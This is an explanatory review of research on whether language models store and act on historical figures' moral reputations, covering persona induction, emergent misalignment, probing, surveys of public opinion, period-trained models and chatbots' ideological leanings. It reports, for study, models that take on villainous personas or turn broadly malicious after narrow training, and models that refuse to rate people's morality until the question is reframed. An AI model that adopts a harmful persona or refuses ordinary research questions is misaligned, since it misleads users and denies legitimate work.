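# Do language models encode the moral reputations of historical figures, and do they act on them?

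## What it means for a model to hold and act on a moral reputation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text, and that text is full of opinions about people. In encyclopedias, school essays, novels and forum arguments, writers praise Abraham Lincoln and condemn Joseph Stalin many thousands of times. The models may have stored these judgments, and the judgments may affect what the chatbots do.

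Three conversations with the same chatbot could involve Stalin in different ways. In the first, a user asks what kind of man Stalin was, and the chatbot describes the famine, the purges and the labour camps. In the second, the user writes "You are Joseph Stalin" and asks how a leader should deal with critical journalists. The third opens with several harmless questions and answers that fit Stalin's life (born in Gori, son of a cobbler, schooled at a seminary). The user then asks about something unrelated, such as the roles of men and women, without ever asking the chatbot to play anyone.

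*Personascope*, a set of tests that Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, tried both instructions and biographical facts as ways to make a model take on a character, with Stalin among the characters. A two-sentence instruction made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 take on Stalin's identity at least as firmly as extra training on Stalin material did. With biographical facts alone, the model often gave the character's name as its own, but its answers to morally loaded questions stayed close to the ordinary chatbot's. A model can therefore call itself Stalin without behaving like him, which is one reason to be careful about what "holding" a reputation means.

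### How people get into a model

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they train the model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of books, web pages and conversations. Predicting well requires a good deal of knowledge about whoever is writing or speaking. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), for example, continuing a speech by Barack Obama well requires some working model of Obama. A few lines of text can be enough to identify their author. In Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a reporter gave a pretrained Llama model 143 words of a colleague's article, and the model named the colleague, although the article was newer than the model.

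A pretrained model has no default character. When asked for the capital of France, it may respond with more quiz questions, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. If the request appears in a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the model will write the Assistant's lines. In post-training, developers build on this by reinforcing helpful, accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones, until the model presents a helpful character, called the assistant, by default.

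A persona is any character a model speaks as, whether the assistant, a real person such as Stalin or a fictional one such as Lord Voldemort. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adopts a looser definition, which counts any consistent quality of a model's responses as a persona. Persona induction means getting a model to speak as a character through instructions, examples in the conversation or further training (fine-tuning).

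As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can study these with a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a property from the activations. If *h* stands for the activations at the name "Stalin", they choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* comes close to how people rate Stalin, with the same *w* and *b* fitted to many other names as well. They then test whether the probe predicts ratings for names not used in the fitting.

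Steering goes further by intervening. Researchers choose a direction *v*, replace *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the push, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes pushing models along a direction that tracks how assistant-like they are. The models took on other identities more readily when pushed away from the assistant end, and were harder to draw into role-play when pushed towards it.

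### Reputation and record

A person's moral reputation is how good or bad people generally consider them to be. Their record is what documents show they did and said. Historians infer from this record what the person was really like, which a language model has no independent way of knowing.

Stalin is an awkward test case because his reputation and his record could lead a model to the same answer. If a Stalin persona defends shooting political opponents, the model may be acting on the world's verdict on him, or it may be drawing only on his speeches, articles and orders, which justify repression. A persona built on that record would probably justify itself in the language of the period, citing class enemies and historical necessity, while one built on the verdict might gloat about the killings.

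Kim, Berczi and Ududec gave various models harmless biographical facts about nine figures and report that the harmful figures "voice their characteristic views on unrelated questions". This description fits a model drawing on the record of a figure's views at least as well as it fits one drawing on a moral verdict on the figure.

Antonio Salieri would make a cleaner test. Legend, and the film *Amadeus*, have him destroy Mozart out of envy. The historical Salieri was a respected court composer who taught Beethoven and Schubert, and there is no good evidence that he poisoned anyone. Ask a Salieri persona how to treat a gifted younger rival, and the legend and the record suggest different answers. (Even this is not perfect, since plenty of web pages exist to correct the legend.)

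Some experimenters check a persona's answers against the historical record. The personas in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) include Charles Darwin, whose documented opinions make this possible. Fictional villains have no such record, and *When role playing do models believe what they say*, a post about the same work, notes that nobody really knows what Voldemort is supposed to think is true. But the Darwin instruction also calls him careful, modest and "evidence-driven", so the model receives the experimenters' own portrait of him along with his name. A fluent performance, on its own, also establishes very little about the person portrayed. AI Engineer (2026), in a conference write-up, raises this question about a Lincoln persona that sounds grave and presidential.

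### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The model knows Stalin was evil" can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Holding a moral reputation may mean only that the model can report it. Researchers test this by asking the model to rate many figures, varying the wording, and comparing the ratings with surveys of people. A good match shows that the model can report the reputations when asked, but not whether they affect its other answers. A neutral reply is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know a figure's reputation, since post-training may have taught it to avoid judging people.

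A stronger claim is that the model represents the reputation internally. The first evidence for this is a probe that uses the model's activations to predict the ratings of names it wasn't trained on. The probe needs controls because notorious dictators are also rulers, mostly men and mostly from the twentieth century, so it could be detecting office or era instead. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Steering along the same direction can show whether the model's output depends on it. Marks and colleagues caution that representations that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those the model acquires later, in which case researchers will tend to find the kinds of representation their tools detect well.

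A model uses a reputation when the reputation changes what it writes while speaking as the person or judging them. A fair test of role-play would compare the Stalin persona with that of another Soviet politician of his generation, on questions that neither man's record answers. To test judgement, researchers can have the assistant mark the same essay under two names, one more admired than the other. If the essay gets better marks for spelling under the admired name, the assistant is showing a halo effect, the tendency to assume that people one likes have other good traits and that people one dislikes have other bad ones.

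The claim that matters most in practice is leakage, which means that a person's reputation affects the model's behaviour in a way no user or developer asked for. For example, a student might discuss Stalin for a history essay, then ask for advice on a quarrel with a flatmate and get harsher advice than they would have otherwise. An experiment to show leakage needs an unrelated task, no instruction to role-play, and a control conversation on similar subject matter about a person with a different reputation. The control is needed to separate the effect of the reputation from the effect of the topic.

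Marks and colleagues use the word in a second sense, writing of "persona leakage" when the assistant's traits appear in text that is not the assistant's. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that stopped just as a coin landed. If the coin came up heads, the user would pose a probability puzzle, and if tails, the user would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many such pairs of tasks, the underlying pretrained model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

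### Three accounts of how a reputation could reach behaviour

The most developed account is the persona selection model, from Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They don't claim that its ingredients are original. The version they posted to a discussion forum, *The persona selection model*, sets it out in four steps. First, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what the assistant might be like. Second, each post-training example acts as evidence, raising the weight of hypotheses that would have predicted its reply and lowering the weight of the others. Third, the result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. Fourth, the character that emerges is a key factor in how the chatbot behaves, though they leave open how much else matters.

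By Bayes' rule, the odds between two candidate characters after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the evidence is under one character than under the other. As an invented example, suppose the odds that the speaker is Stalin and not the assistant start at 1 to 10,000, and each biographical fact is ten times likelier to come from Stalin. After two facts the odds are 1 to 100, after four they are even, and after six they are 100 to 1. The character therefore barely changes at first, then flips within a few facts. Berczi, Kim and colleagues apply this reasoning to their experiments with biographical facts in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*.

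Moral character matters here because traits tend to occur together. In most text, someone who does one cruel thing is more likely to do others. Marks and colleagues rely on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after developers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write insecure code. When asked afterwards which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model named Hitler, Goebbels and Himmler, according to Understanding AI. Marks and colleagues explain that adding security holes to someone's code unasked is evidence of a malicious character. When the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, the same training no longer produces the broad effect, because the model is only doing what the user asked.

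*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that the training damages the model's capacity to keep characters distinct and consistent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the internal features involved to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause the misbehaviour, but training on instructions and replies written from the same content did. That might be because a villainous reply in the assistant's place is much stronger evidence about the assistant than a story about a villain is.

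A commenter on the forum version objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result, a model that showed no malice after the training, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones. A co-author replied that the training examples look deliberate, and pointed to another experiment, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began answering as if it were the nineteenth century. The commenter agreed that the opposite result would have been harder to explain in that case, but wanted predictions made in advance.

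Plain role-play is a simpler explanation: the user seems to want Stalin, so the assistant plays him, as it would write a sonnet if asked. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term more broadly, treating chatbot behaviour in general as role-play so that we can describe it in everyday psychological words without implying that the software has a human mind. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that the role is not a single character fixed when the dialogue starts. In this broader sense the assistant is also a role, and the idea overlaps with persona selection. The real alternative to persona selection is the narrower version, in which the assistant remains the assistant throughout and follows what it takes to be an instruction.

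Role-play may partly explain how models act on a moral reputation. A reader who tried to repeat the biographical-facts experiment got replies suggesting that the user was piecing together somebody's profile. The experimenters answered that the effect is "largely role-play", though they still connect it with persona selection. In *Personascope*, the instruction "You are Lord Voldemort" alone moved GPT-4.1's answers towards harm by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 when the instruction also asked for answers in character. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* uses a simulated John F. Kennedy to examine a separate dispute, over whether a model in this position performs a character or becomes one.

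Word association does not require a model to represent anyone's character. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that a model told "He likes yellow" and asked for the man's job answered that he drives a school bus. They call this semantic leakage. They measured it by running each prompt with and without the irrelevant concept (here, yellow) and counting how often the output was closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt included it. The rate would be 50% with no leakage. Across 13 models, it ranged from 61% to 86%, depending on the model and the similarity measure.

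Newer models also let a word in the prompt influence later text. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a story. A second model, shown two stories, picked the one that went with the word up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When told to avoid every association with the word, most models overcorrected so much that the second model did worse than chance. The secret word had no detectable effect on short jokes. By the same mechanism, Stalin's name could lead a model to mention camps and purges and adopt a grim tone without drawing on any moral judgment of Stalin.

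The accounts can mix, and one conversation might involve all three. None of them settles whether a model responds to a figure's reputation or to the figure's record, so testing that requires figures like Salieri, whose reputation and record differ. The accounts' proponents do not spell out predictions for the Stalin conversations, but the following seem fair.

| Situation | Persona selection | Plain role-play | Word association |
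|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks about Stalin, then about something unrelated | Little change, since the question is poor evidence that the assistant is Stalin | No change, since nobody requested a performance | Some drift in theme and tone, mostly in open-ended writing |
| The assistant's earlier answers fit Stalin's life | A sudden switch after enough facts, reaching unrelated opinions | A switch only if the facts look like a cue to play him | Drift towards Soviet subject matter, with no claim to be Stalin |
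| The conversation includes a historian's account of Stalin's crimes | Little change, since the speaker is a historian | No change | At least as much drift as Stalin's own words would cause |
| The user asks the model to drop the character | A return that gets harder as evidence for the character piles up | A full return | No difference, since the words are still in the conversation |

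## How texts and public opinion rate historical figures

A model can learn a historical figure's moral reputation only if people have opinions about that figure's morality and write them down. Where people disagree, what the model learns also depends on whose writing it was trained on. Opinion surveys give a rough idea of how much people agree.

Hanke, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *“Heroes” and “Villains” of World History across Cultures*, surveyed 6,902 university students in 37 countries, mostly in 2007 and 2008. The students rated 40 figures from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), with 4 as neutral. To choose the figures, the researchers used earlier surveys in which people from 24 countries had named figures from world history themselves. Anyone who made the top ten in at least two countries qualified, and the researchers added the founders of religions. They left out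 175 students who had skipped more than a third of the answers. Some of the results:

| Figure | Mean rating | Variation between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 6.11 | 0.06 |
| Mother Teresa | 6.07 | 0.08 |
| Mahatma Gandhi | 5.90 | 0.13 |
| Isaac Newton | 5.74 | 0.05 |
| Abraham Lincoln | 5.18 | 0.19 |
| Buddha | 5.06 | 0.04 |
| Genghis Khan | 3.81 | 0.14 |
| Mao Zedong | 3.50 | 0.19 |
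| Joseph Stalin | 2.84 | 0.21 |
| George W. Bush | 2.58 | 0.13 |
| Saddam Hussein | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Osama bin Laden | 2.17 | 0.25 |
| Adolf Hitler | 1.76 | 0.16 |

The last column is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in a figure's ratings that lies between countries. It averaged 0.10 for the eight most admired figures and 0.18 for the eight least admired, so countries agreed more about heroes than about villains. They disagreed least about scientists and most about Saddam Hussein, followed by the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yatsen (0.26) and then bin Laden. Students in Chinese societies rated Sun higher than other students did, and students in the four Muslim-majority countries surveyed (Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and Tunisia) rated Saddam and bin Laden close to neutral. Countries also disagreed more about Hitler, who ranked last overall, than about Einstein.

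Still, most of the disagreement was between students from the same country. Even for Saddam, differences within countries accounted for nearly three quarters of the variation. Buddha's ratings varied the most of all 40 figures, but his average rating hardly differed between countries.

For this reason the researchers also grouped students by their pattern of ratings, regardless of nationality. About three quarters fell into two groups that admired humanitarians and condemned dictators, and differed mainly over religious figures. Another 16%, whom the researchers called "political realists", also admired scientists and humanitarians but rated communist dictators and conquerors somewhat positively. This group made up 82% of the Chinese sample and almost none of the American one. A model trained mostly on Chinese text could therefore rate Mao differently from one trained mostly on American text,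 even if each reflected its sources accurately.

Researchers can compare a model's ratings with these averages, but the survey is an imperfect measure of moral reputation. It measured positive and negative feelings, which include admiration for talent. Newton came fifth, presumably because the students admired his physics. Scores near 4 are also hard to interpret, because students had to rate everyone, even people they knew little about. The Qin Emperor's 4.00 may reflect ignorance more than mixed feelings.

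Ratings also depend on when they were collected. Students rated Bush below Stalin, who was responsible for far more deaths, and Hanke and colleagues take this as a sign that recent events strongly influence ratings. A model that now rates Bush higher than the students did may be following later opinion. The students also don't represent the whole population of their countries, and the sample leans heavily towards Europe.

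### Whose lives people write about

The students had to rate everyone on the list, but writers choose their subjects. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (Yu, Ronen and colleagues, 2016) presents a dataset that measures how much attention famous people receive. The researchers started with about 2.4 million people in Freebase, an open database. They found 997,276 of them on Wikipedia and kept the 11,341 who had articles in more than 25 languages in May 2013. They used each person's English article to find the articles in other languages, which would leave out anyone without an English article.

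The simplest measure of fame in the dataset is *L*, the number of language editions with an article about the person. The fuller measure, the Historical Popularity Index, is

HPI = ln *L* + ln *L\** + log₄ *A* + ln *v* − ln *CV*.

*L\** is an effective number of languages, which equals *L* if page views are spread evenly over the editions and falls to 1 if all the views are of one edition. *A* is the number of years since the person's birth, *v* is the number of page views outside the English edition, and *CV* measures how much the views fluctuate over time, so that a brief burst of interest counts for less. People born less than 70 years before 2013 also lose (70 − *A*)/7 points. A 35-year-old footballer loses 5 points and would need about 150 times as many non-English page views to offset the loss.

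The formula does not include whether people approve of the person. A tyrant and a humanitarian with the same readership, spread over the same languages and centuries, get the same score. The index can show that a model has probably seen a lot of text about someone, but not what opinion that text expresses.

Wikipedia's editors also affect who appears in the dataset. According to Yu and colleagues, they are disproportionately English-speaking, Western, male and highly educated, and they favour recent people. Counting languages corrects some of this. The dataset has over 1,000 soccer players but only one American football player, O. J. Simpson, who is also famous for other reasons. Biographies still favour individuals over groups, and a person whose admirers write in a widely translated language is more likely to become known elsewhere.

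Researchers who draw their test names from a list like this will get people who appear often in models' training data. Their findings may not hold for someone like Heather Fargo, a former mayor of Sacramento whom Yu and colleagues give as an example of local fame. A person who appears in only a few documents might have no stable reputation in a model, or might have the reputation that one hostile article gave them.

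Counting languages also hides differences in how each edition treats the same person. Volunteers write the editions largely independently, so articles in 40 languages could all give the same praise or split between two irreconcilable accounts. *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent the past (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), sets two conflicting views of the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay from older books side by side. An official commission in British India wrote in 1882 that his advocacy had "turned the scale" in favour of English education there. In 1922, the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu replied, in effect, that Indians had introduced Western education themselves and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. The account that later writers repeated more often will probably have more influence on a model trained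 on both books.

### Recovering moral judgment from word statistics

Before ChatGPT appeared, researchers had shown that word statistics reflect moral judgments. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, traced such judgments through two centuries of English books. For each decade, they used a separate set of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts.

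They took words from a psychological dictionary of virtues and vices and averaged the embeddings of the virtue words to get one central point, then did the same for the vice words. The probability that a new word *q* belongs to either class is proportional to exp(−‖*q* − *m*‖), where ‖*q* − *m*‖ is the word's distance from that class's central point *m*. If a word lies 1.0 from the virtue point and 1.5 from the vice point, the odds that it counts as a virtue are e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1.

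The method did well on words whose classification was already known. When the researchers removed one dictionary word at a time and classified it from the rest, they got 90% right on virtue against vice, compared with 50% by chance. The match with ordinary people's ratings of how pleasant about 12,000 words are was looser, with a correlation of 0.43. (They expected an imperfect match, since "dessert" is pleasant without being virtuous.)

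The word "slavery" moved from the border between virtue and vice around 1800 to the middle of vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" initially had overtones of subversion but came to be associated with fairness.

These are concepts, and the method would work less well for people. It gives each word one embedding per decade, so the embedding for "Lincoln" would mix the president with the city in Nebraska. A more serious problem is that good people often appear in texts about terrible things. Anne Frank's name occurs mostly alongside persecution and murder, so a method based on context might well place her nearer to vice than to virtue.

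Something similar may have happened with "jew", which Xie and colleagues did test. They found that it was among the words that had moved fastest towards moral relevance, and their method assigned it to the category "degradation" in twentieth-century text. Antisemitic writing could produce that result, but so could writing about the persecution of Jews, and the distances alone don't distinguish the two.

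Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for moral judgments in BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?", computed an embedding for each question, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the embeddings varied most. They scored any phrase by the dot product of its embedding with that direction, and rescaled the results so that killing people scored −1.

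The scores took some account of context. For instance, "killing time" got 0.4, and "helping a thief" got −0.2 although "helping" on its own got 0.5. Across the phrases in the study, the scores correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. Some results were odd, such as the score of −0.6 for "eating meat", which the online participants gave 0.8.

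The phrase "moral direction" overstates how easily the researchers found a single moral scale in the model. They derived the direction from verbs they had chosen as clearly good, neutral or bad, and it accounted for only 26% of the variation among those verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, the main direction correlated at best moderately with people's answers. BERT's embeddings did contain moral information, but the researchers needed a good idea of what they were looking for to extract it.

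They also used the score to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, by discarding possible next words that made the text score too low. Among prompts that already leaned towards abuse, the filter reduced the share that led to at least one toxic continuation from 71% to 31%. The score is therefore useful as an outside check, but it would take a steering experiment to establish that BERT or GPT-2 relied on the moral direction in producing its own output.

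Researchers have mostly stopped using both methods. To measure attitudes in old documents, they increasingly have a large language model read and classify the text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, report on a workshop where researchers had done this with proverbs, to measure values such as the work ethic, and with British wills from 1300 to 1850, to separate sincere religious feeling from stock phrases. A model that can follow a sentence is much more likely to distinguish an accusation from a report of one. To study the models themselves, researchers now question chatbots and examine the activations of newer models, including their embeddings of names.

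### Models trained only on old text

Modern models are limited as historians, though, because their training text covers what happened next. Göttlich and colleagues argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, so they trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, only on texts from before chosen cut-off dates. These models also provide a natural experiment on reputation. If a model gets its moral judgments from its training text, one trained only on old text should reproduce the judgments of that time.

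The best-known example is *talkie*, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained on 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English from before 1931. They also trained a twin on the modern web, using the same design and amount of computation. talkie-lm offers the twin specifically for comparing old and modern models (*talkie 13b*).

Other models are trained on text that ends earlier. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM and compares it with several others, including GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM, whose text ends in 1875. In principle, someone could ask all these models the same questions about Napoleon to see how his reputation changed. But the models range from 340 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), so an odd answer from a smaller model might be a mistake.

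Models trained on historical texts reproduce the prejudices in those texts. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that the output of its Classical Chinese model repeats old views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports examples from models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model continued with a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model adopted the tone of a demographer and made up contradictory population figures. Given an ordinary news opening, the larger model wrote a birth notice with no ethnic content. These are single samples, and the wording of the first prompt made a prejudiced continuation likely.

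Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more systematically in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is", and had each model supply a verdict and a reason. They drew 25 answers per sentence from each model and generally kept one that took the side the model took most often. For the marriage sentence, they kept talkie's answer "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

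The two models were on opposite sides of ten of the twelve questions. All twelve were about practices rather than people: married women's paid work, women in high office, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, same-sex relations, openly gay teachers, interracial marriage, physical punishment of children, capital punishment, euthanasia and police permits for guns.

Ten out of twelve overstates how much the two models differ on moral questions in general, because the researchers looked for contested questions. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers restricted it to two options, which turned some of its evasions into disagreements.

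It is also uncertain how well talkie's answers match the opinions of its own time. They agreed with the majority in the earliest available poll on five of the eight questions from the polling company Gallup, but those polls began only in the mid-1930s. The paper is inconsistent about whether the experiment used the version of talkie trained for conversation or the version without that training.

Another difficulty is that GPT-5.5, the comparison model, is newer, more capable and much more heavily post-trained than talkie, so the age of the text cannot explain the whole difference between them. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest the modern twin as a better match. Even the twin would be an imperfect match, because scanning errors make old text harder to learn from. In tests by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30%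 as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised that to about 70%.

The experiment mainly tested how people responded to the models. After a session with talkie, participants lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a 7-point scale. After a session with GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. A conversation with a model can therefore lower people's opinion of a past generation, at least for a few minutes.

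Judgments about practices probably affect judgments about people. A model that rates contraception as wrong would presumably rate Margaret Sanger lower because she campaigned for it. But people often admire someone while rejecting part of what that person stood for, so researchers can't reliably infer the second kind of judgment from the first and would have to ask about named people.

*Chronologic* comes closest. Its 866 questions cover 1831 to 1930 and mostly call for an answer that a particular kind of writer might have given. One is about how central Basu would have considered Macaulay to Western education in India. It tests whether a model can reproduce one side's view of a named man, though that view concerns Macaulay's importance more than his character.

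On questions that call for a short passage suited to a given writer or publication, talkie gave the highest probability to the authentic answer 25% of the time, compared with 14% for its modern twin. Each question had three to seven wrong answers, so random guessing would score between 12% and 25%. Talkie is better than its twin, but it is far from a reliable guide to what a given writer thought of anyone. Underwood and colleagues found that when models had to write their own answers, the period models were not competitive with commercial ones.

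Neither study had a period model rate a list of people, although the materials for such a test exist. About two thirds of the figures in the survey by Hanke and colleagues were already well known by 1930. Researchers could give talkie and its twin unfinished sentences about each of these figures and compare the judgments in the completions. They should use the versions without conversational training, because talkie's developers used modern Claude models to grade its answers and chat with it during post-training. They should also leave out Hitler, Stalin and Churchill, because talkie's training data accidentally includes some text about the Second World War.

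Gandhi and Columbus would be the most informative names. Many British writers of the 1920s saw Gandhi as a dangerous agitator, and Columbus had not yet received most of the criticism he gets today. If reputations come from the training text, talkie should rate Gandhi lower and Columbus higher than its twin does. Newton would serve as a control because his standing has changed much less.

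## What models say when asked about famous people

Researchers can ask a modern chatbot directly what people think of someone, rather than giving it a sentence to finish, and chatbots are good at answering. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures with ratings by 600 people.

They used a short questionnaire with two items for each of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. For each item, they asked GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 7 how much "most people would agree or disagree" with a statement such as "I see Donald Trump as extraverted, enthusiastic". They started a new conversation every time so that one answer could not influence the next, and ran the procedure ten times with nearly identical results.

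GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.76 (openness) to 0.87 (agreeableness), about as well as those of models the same researchers had earlier trained on embeddings of the names. The typical human rater's correlation with the average was lower, at 0.56 to 0.66. This gap is less surprising given that the human raters gave their own opinions, whereas GPT-4 had to estimate the general opinion. Correlations for the older GPT-3.5 ranged from 0.25 to 0.77.

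Agreeableness is the closest of the five traits to moral goodness, but it is not the same thing. GPT-4's ten least agreeable figures include Joseph Kony, Saddam Hussein, Osama bin Laden and Heinrich Himmler. The ten most agreeable include Mother Teresa, Rosa Parks and Anne Frank, so GPT-4 distinguished Frank from the people who persecuted her. But that list also includes the television cook Julia Child, presumably because she was warm and cheerful. The ten least extraverted figures include Stephen Hawking and Elizabeth II as well as Himmler and the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. GPT-4 must therefore have learned more about these people than where they fall on a single scale from good to bad.

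### Knowing a reputation and endorsing it

Because the question was about "most people", the high correlations don't show that GPT-4 would judge anyone as the public does. An atheist can correctly report that Catholics revere John Paul II, and GPT-4 could accurately describe Himmler's reputation even if it would give a different verdict when asked for its own.

A model's wording sometimes shows whether it is stating a moral judgment as its own or reporting other people's. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots had to tell simulated users whether Nazism was evil. Some users were neutral, and others complained that the Nazis "get judged way too harshly by history". GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemma gave the sympathetic users the most condemning answer on the scale at every turn, and Mistral did so 81% of the time. In its other answers, Mistral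 still called Nazism evil but attributed the judgment to "historical consensus".

Even a first-person verdict may only be wording that post-training has encouraged. The test was also about Nazism, which is a movement rather than a person and one of the easiest cases to judge. Still, it shows that these chatbots don't always only report what others think, and that a user's sympathies hardly changed the answer.

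Models can also be wrong about what the public thinks. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compares models' estimates of how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates with polls. The models consistently overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. They underestimated Trump's compared with two polls and overestimated it compared with three others, so the polls disagreed with each other. Opinion of a politician shifts during a campaign, so a model trained months earlier will probably do better with people whose reputations settled long ago.

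### Describing first and rating afterwards

Few users ask a chatbot to rate someone from 1 to 7, and small changes in wording can change the answers to such questions. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) wanted a test closer to ordinary use. In late 2024 they had 19 models describe 3,991 people in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), using each model only in the languages it supported.

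They took the people from a 2020 release of Pantheon, a database of famous biographies. They kept those who had a full name, were born after 1850, did not die before 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. Of these, they included every social activist and diplomat, but set a minimum level of fame for other occupations, which was lower for politicians and soldiers than for everyone else. More than half of the resulting "political persons" are politicians or military figures, but the list also includes people from other fields, such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku.

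The test has two stages. First, the researchers gave a model only the prompt "Tell me about Edward Snowden". Then they opened a new conversation with the same model, pasted in its description as something "someone wrote", and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose between "very negative", "negative", "neutral", "positive" and "very positive". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a factual summary of Snowden's leaks and then rated that summary neutral.

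The researchers chose this design after trial runs. When they added a question about the person's morality between the two stages, models often refused to answer. Presenting the description as a stranger's work made refusals much rarer.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to compare each description with the Wikipedia summary. They dropped about 14% of the responses, either because the model being tested had refused or because its description did not match the summary well enough. After further checks, 257,417 of 307,307 responses remained.

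An invented example shows how the answers become a score. Suppose five American models describe the same trade unionist and rate their descriptions "very positive", "positive", "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The five options on the scale are worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, from most to least positive, so the unionist's average is

(1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.65.

If five Chinese models average 0.40 for the same person, the gap is 0.25, or one step on the answer scale. This calculation treats the step from "neutral" to "positive" as equal to the step from "positive" to "very positive", which Buyl and colleagues admit is debatable.

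To find broader patterns, the researchers also had GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and attach tags from a list of 61, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. They then calculated the average score of everyone with a given tag for each of the 77 combinations of model and language.

### What the descriptions revealed

Buyl and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main differences among the 77 combinations. The largest dimension accounted for 54.7% of the variation and ran from what they call progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The next accounted for 11.3% and ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. The researchers chose these names by interpreting the tags at each end.

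An earlier preprint with the same title, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), reports the same two percentages but calls the scores "moral assessments". The journal version refers instead to sentiment and how positively a description portrays someone. The newer wording is better because a glowing description of a physicist may be about their physics rather than their morals.

The percentages also don't measure how much the models agreed overall, because the researchers were looking for disagreement and first subtracted the average for each tag and for each combination. For example, every model in every language rated its description of Nicholas Winton, who rescued children from Czechoslovakia before the Second World War, "very positive", but the percentages don't reflect that consensus.

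The models' descriptions varied with the language of the question. In English, French and Spanish, they were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and the environment. In Russian they were more critical of the West, and in Arabic they were relatively positive about advocates of free markets. Part of the variation comes from which models were used, since the three Russian models answered only in Russian and English.

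The clearest contrast is between Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese and American companies' models answering in English. Buyl and colleagues ranked people by the gap between the two groups' scores. Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists dominated the list of people whom the American models described more favourably, while Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders dominated the corresponding list for the Chinese models, with some exceptions.

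Chinese and American students differed over communist dictators in a similar way in the survey by Hanke and colleagues, so the models may have learned a real difference in reputation. But the scores are relative, so a Soviet leader could be on the second list because the Chinese models' descriptions were mildly negative and the American models' were strongly negative.

American models also differed from one another when answering in English. Google's Gemini was more favourable than the others to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, centralised authority and economic self-reliance. The researchers picked these two because they were furthest apart in the first analysis, so the contrast is the widest they could have found.

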